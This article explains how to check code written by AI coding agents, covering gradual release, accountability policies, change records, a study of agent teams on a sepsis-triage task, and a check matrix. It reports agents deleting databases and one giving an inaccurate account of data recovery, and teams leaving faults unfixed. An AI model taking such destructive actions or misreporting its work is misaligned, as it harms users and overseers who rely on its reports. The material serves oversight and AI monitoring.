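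This works only if somebody notices the wrong charge. An error counter won't detect it, because the order appears to go through normally. The shop needs a check that compares each charge with the prices in the basket. The invoice flaw is even harder to detect, because the server treats every stolen page as a successful request. A shop with 20 orders a day learns very little from 2% of them, so its staff would do better to place test orders themselves.

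Undoing a change is easy for code and much harder for data. If the new version merges two columns of customer addresses and deletes the originals, reinstalling the old version won't restore them. The usual solution is to keep the old columns until the trial is over, which works like Railway's 48-hour delay. Some damage can't be undone, such as a stranger copying a private record.

The case for gradual release rests on this arithmetic and on long experience with human-written software, more than on trials with agents' code. The case should be at least as strong when nobody has read the new version.

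### A record, and a person who answers for the code

Large open-source projects have had to decide who is responsible for generated code. The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use a coding assistant to name it in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person takes full responsibility for the change. In 2025 the QEMU project, whose software lets one kind of computer imitate another, adopted a stricter policy. It declines any contribution believed to contain generated code, because the copyright position was unclear. Both policies depend largely on contributors' honesty, since reviewers often can't tell whether a tool generated the code.

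A record of how each change was made is most useful after something goes wrong. If a company learns that one model tends to load uploaded files unsafely, as Kimi K3 did in the YAML task, it can search for everything that model wrote. To do this, it needs to have stored the model and harness versions, the prompt, the test results and the name of the person who approved each change. Knowing only what percentage of the company's code was machine-written wouldn't help anyone find the faulty file.

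A log records which command ran, when, and with whose token. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because the model writes it afterwards from whatever is in its context window, and it can sound convincing without being accurate. After the two database deletions, both agents produced dramatic confessions. Replit's agent, which called its action "a catastrophic failure on my part", had earlier been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

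There is little evidence that labels or named owners reduce the number of faults. The argument for naming a person is mainly practical. When customers report wrong charges on a Saturday night, somebody has to know that turning off the checkout is their job and have permission to do it.

### When several agents share the work

A team of agents can produce a faulty project even when each agent does its own part correctly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

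No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average cost per patient to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and according to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 36 points with Opus 4.7. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams scored only 3 points worse than its single agents. A model that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

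Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the recommender.

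The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the results for the sepsis task, estimated across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | +31.8 points |
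| Single agent, no team | +24.1 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Adding a safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the models. The improvement was much more reliable when the project manager also wrote a specification before dividing up the work, though Opus 4.6's recommender teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Each part of the sepsis program could look fine while the whole program sent sick patients home. Reviewing agents were useful in the Bun translation, but there a reviewer could compare each translated file with its original.

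All the teams used Claude models, and the tasks forced a choice between two goals, which most programming doesn't do. Still, it takes little effort to write down what must never happen and to give one agent responsibility for the finished product, with permission to change any part of it.

### Checks for three projects

The last column of this scheme separates the evidence, which concerns the individual checks, from the judgement of how much of each check a project needs. That judgement depends on who could get hurt and whether anyone could undo the harm.

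| Check | Personal script | Shop that takes payments | Code that trains or monitors an AI model | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | A few real examples | Hidden tests of prices, refunds and access to other customers' data | Hidden cases with known answers, including deliberate faults | Strong evidence that they find missed faults; choosing the cases is judgement |
| Formal proof | None | Perhaps the price calculation | Short functions that decide what counts as a failure | Evidence on small programs; where it is worth the trouble is judgement |
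| Limits on the agent | A copy of the files | Invented customers and no live passwords | No access to live runs, stored answers or the monitor's logs | Documented accidents |
| Release | Keep the old version | A few orders first, with a tested way back | Run beside the old version and compare | Arithmetic and long practice |
| Human reading | Optional | Login, payments and every query that returns customer data | Every line that affects a safety result | Mostly judgement |
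| Responsibility | The user | A named person who can close the checkout | A named person who can stop the run, and a full record of changes | Mostly judgement |
| Teams of agents | One agent is enough | One agent tests the whole purchase | A safety lead and a written specification | Experiments on Claude models only |

A user can check a script that renames holiday photos by date without reading its code. The worst likely result is that it overwrites some of the photos, so the user should run it on a copy of the folder and then look at the files. This takes a minute and protects the photos better than spending an afternoon reading the code. If the script later starts sending photos to other people, it needs stricter checks.

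The shop puts other people's money and addresses at risk, and its customers can't inspect the code. The owner should leave card numbers to a payment company, so that they never reach the shop's own server. The owner may also need to pay someone to read the most sensitive code, and a security audit by a separate agent is also sensible. If the owner can't afford all this, a ready-made shop service is probably a better choice than an unchecked program.

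Code that monitors an AI model needs the strictest checks of the three, because a fault, such as the safety test recording time-outs as refusals, can make a dangerous model look safe. Before trusting that test, the team could run it on 300 replies whose correct labels are known, including refusals, harmful answers and time-outs. If it labels all 300 correctly, its error rate on similar replies is probably below 1%. The team should also count the time-outs separately, since a handful of them would be too few to show that the test handles time-outs reliably.

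The function that counts refusals is short enough for an agent to prove that it never counts a time-out as a refusal, provided someone has thought to check for time-outs. The team can also run the new test beside the old one and have a person read the replies where the two disagree. The agent that writes the code shouldn't be able to change the known answers, and the person who approves the code shouldn't have a deadline that depends on the model passing.
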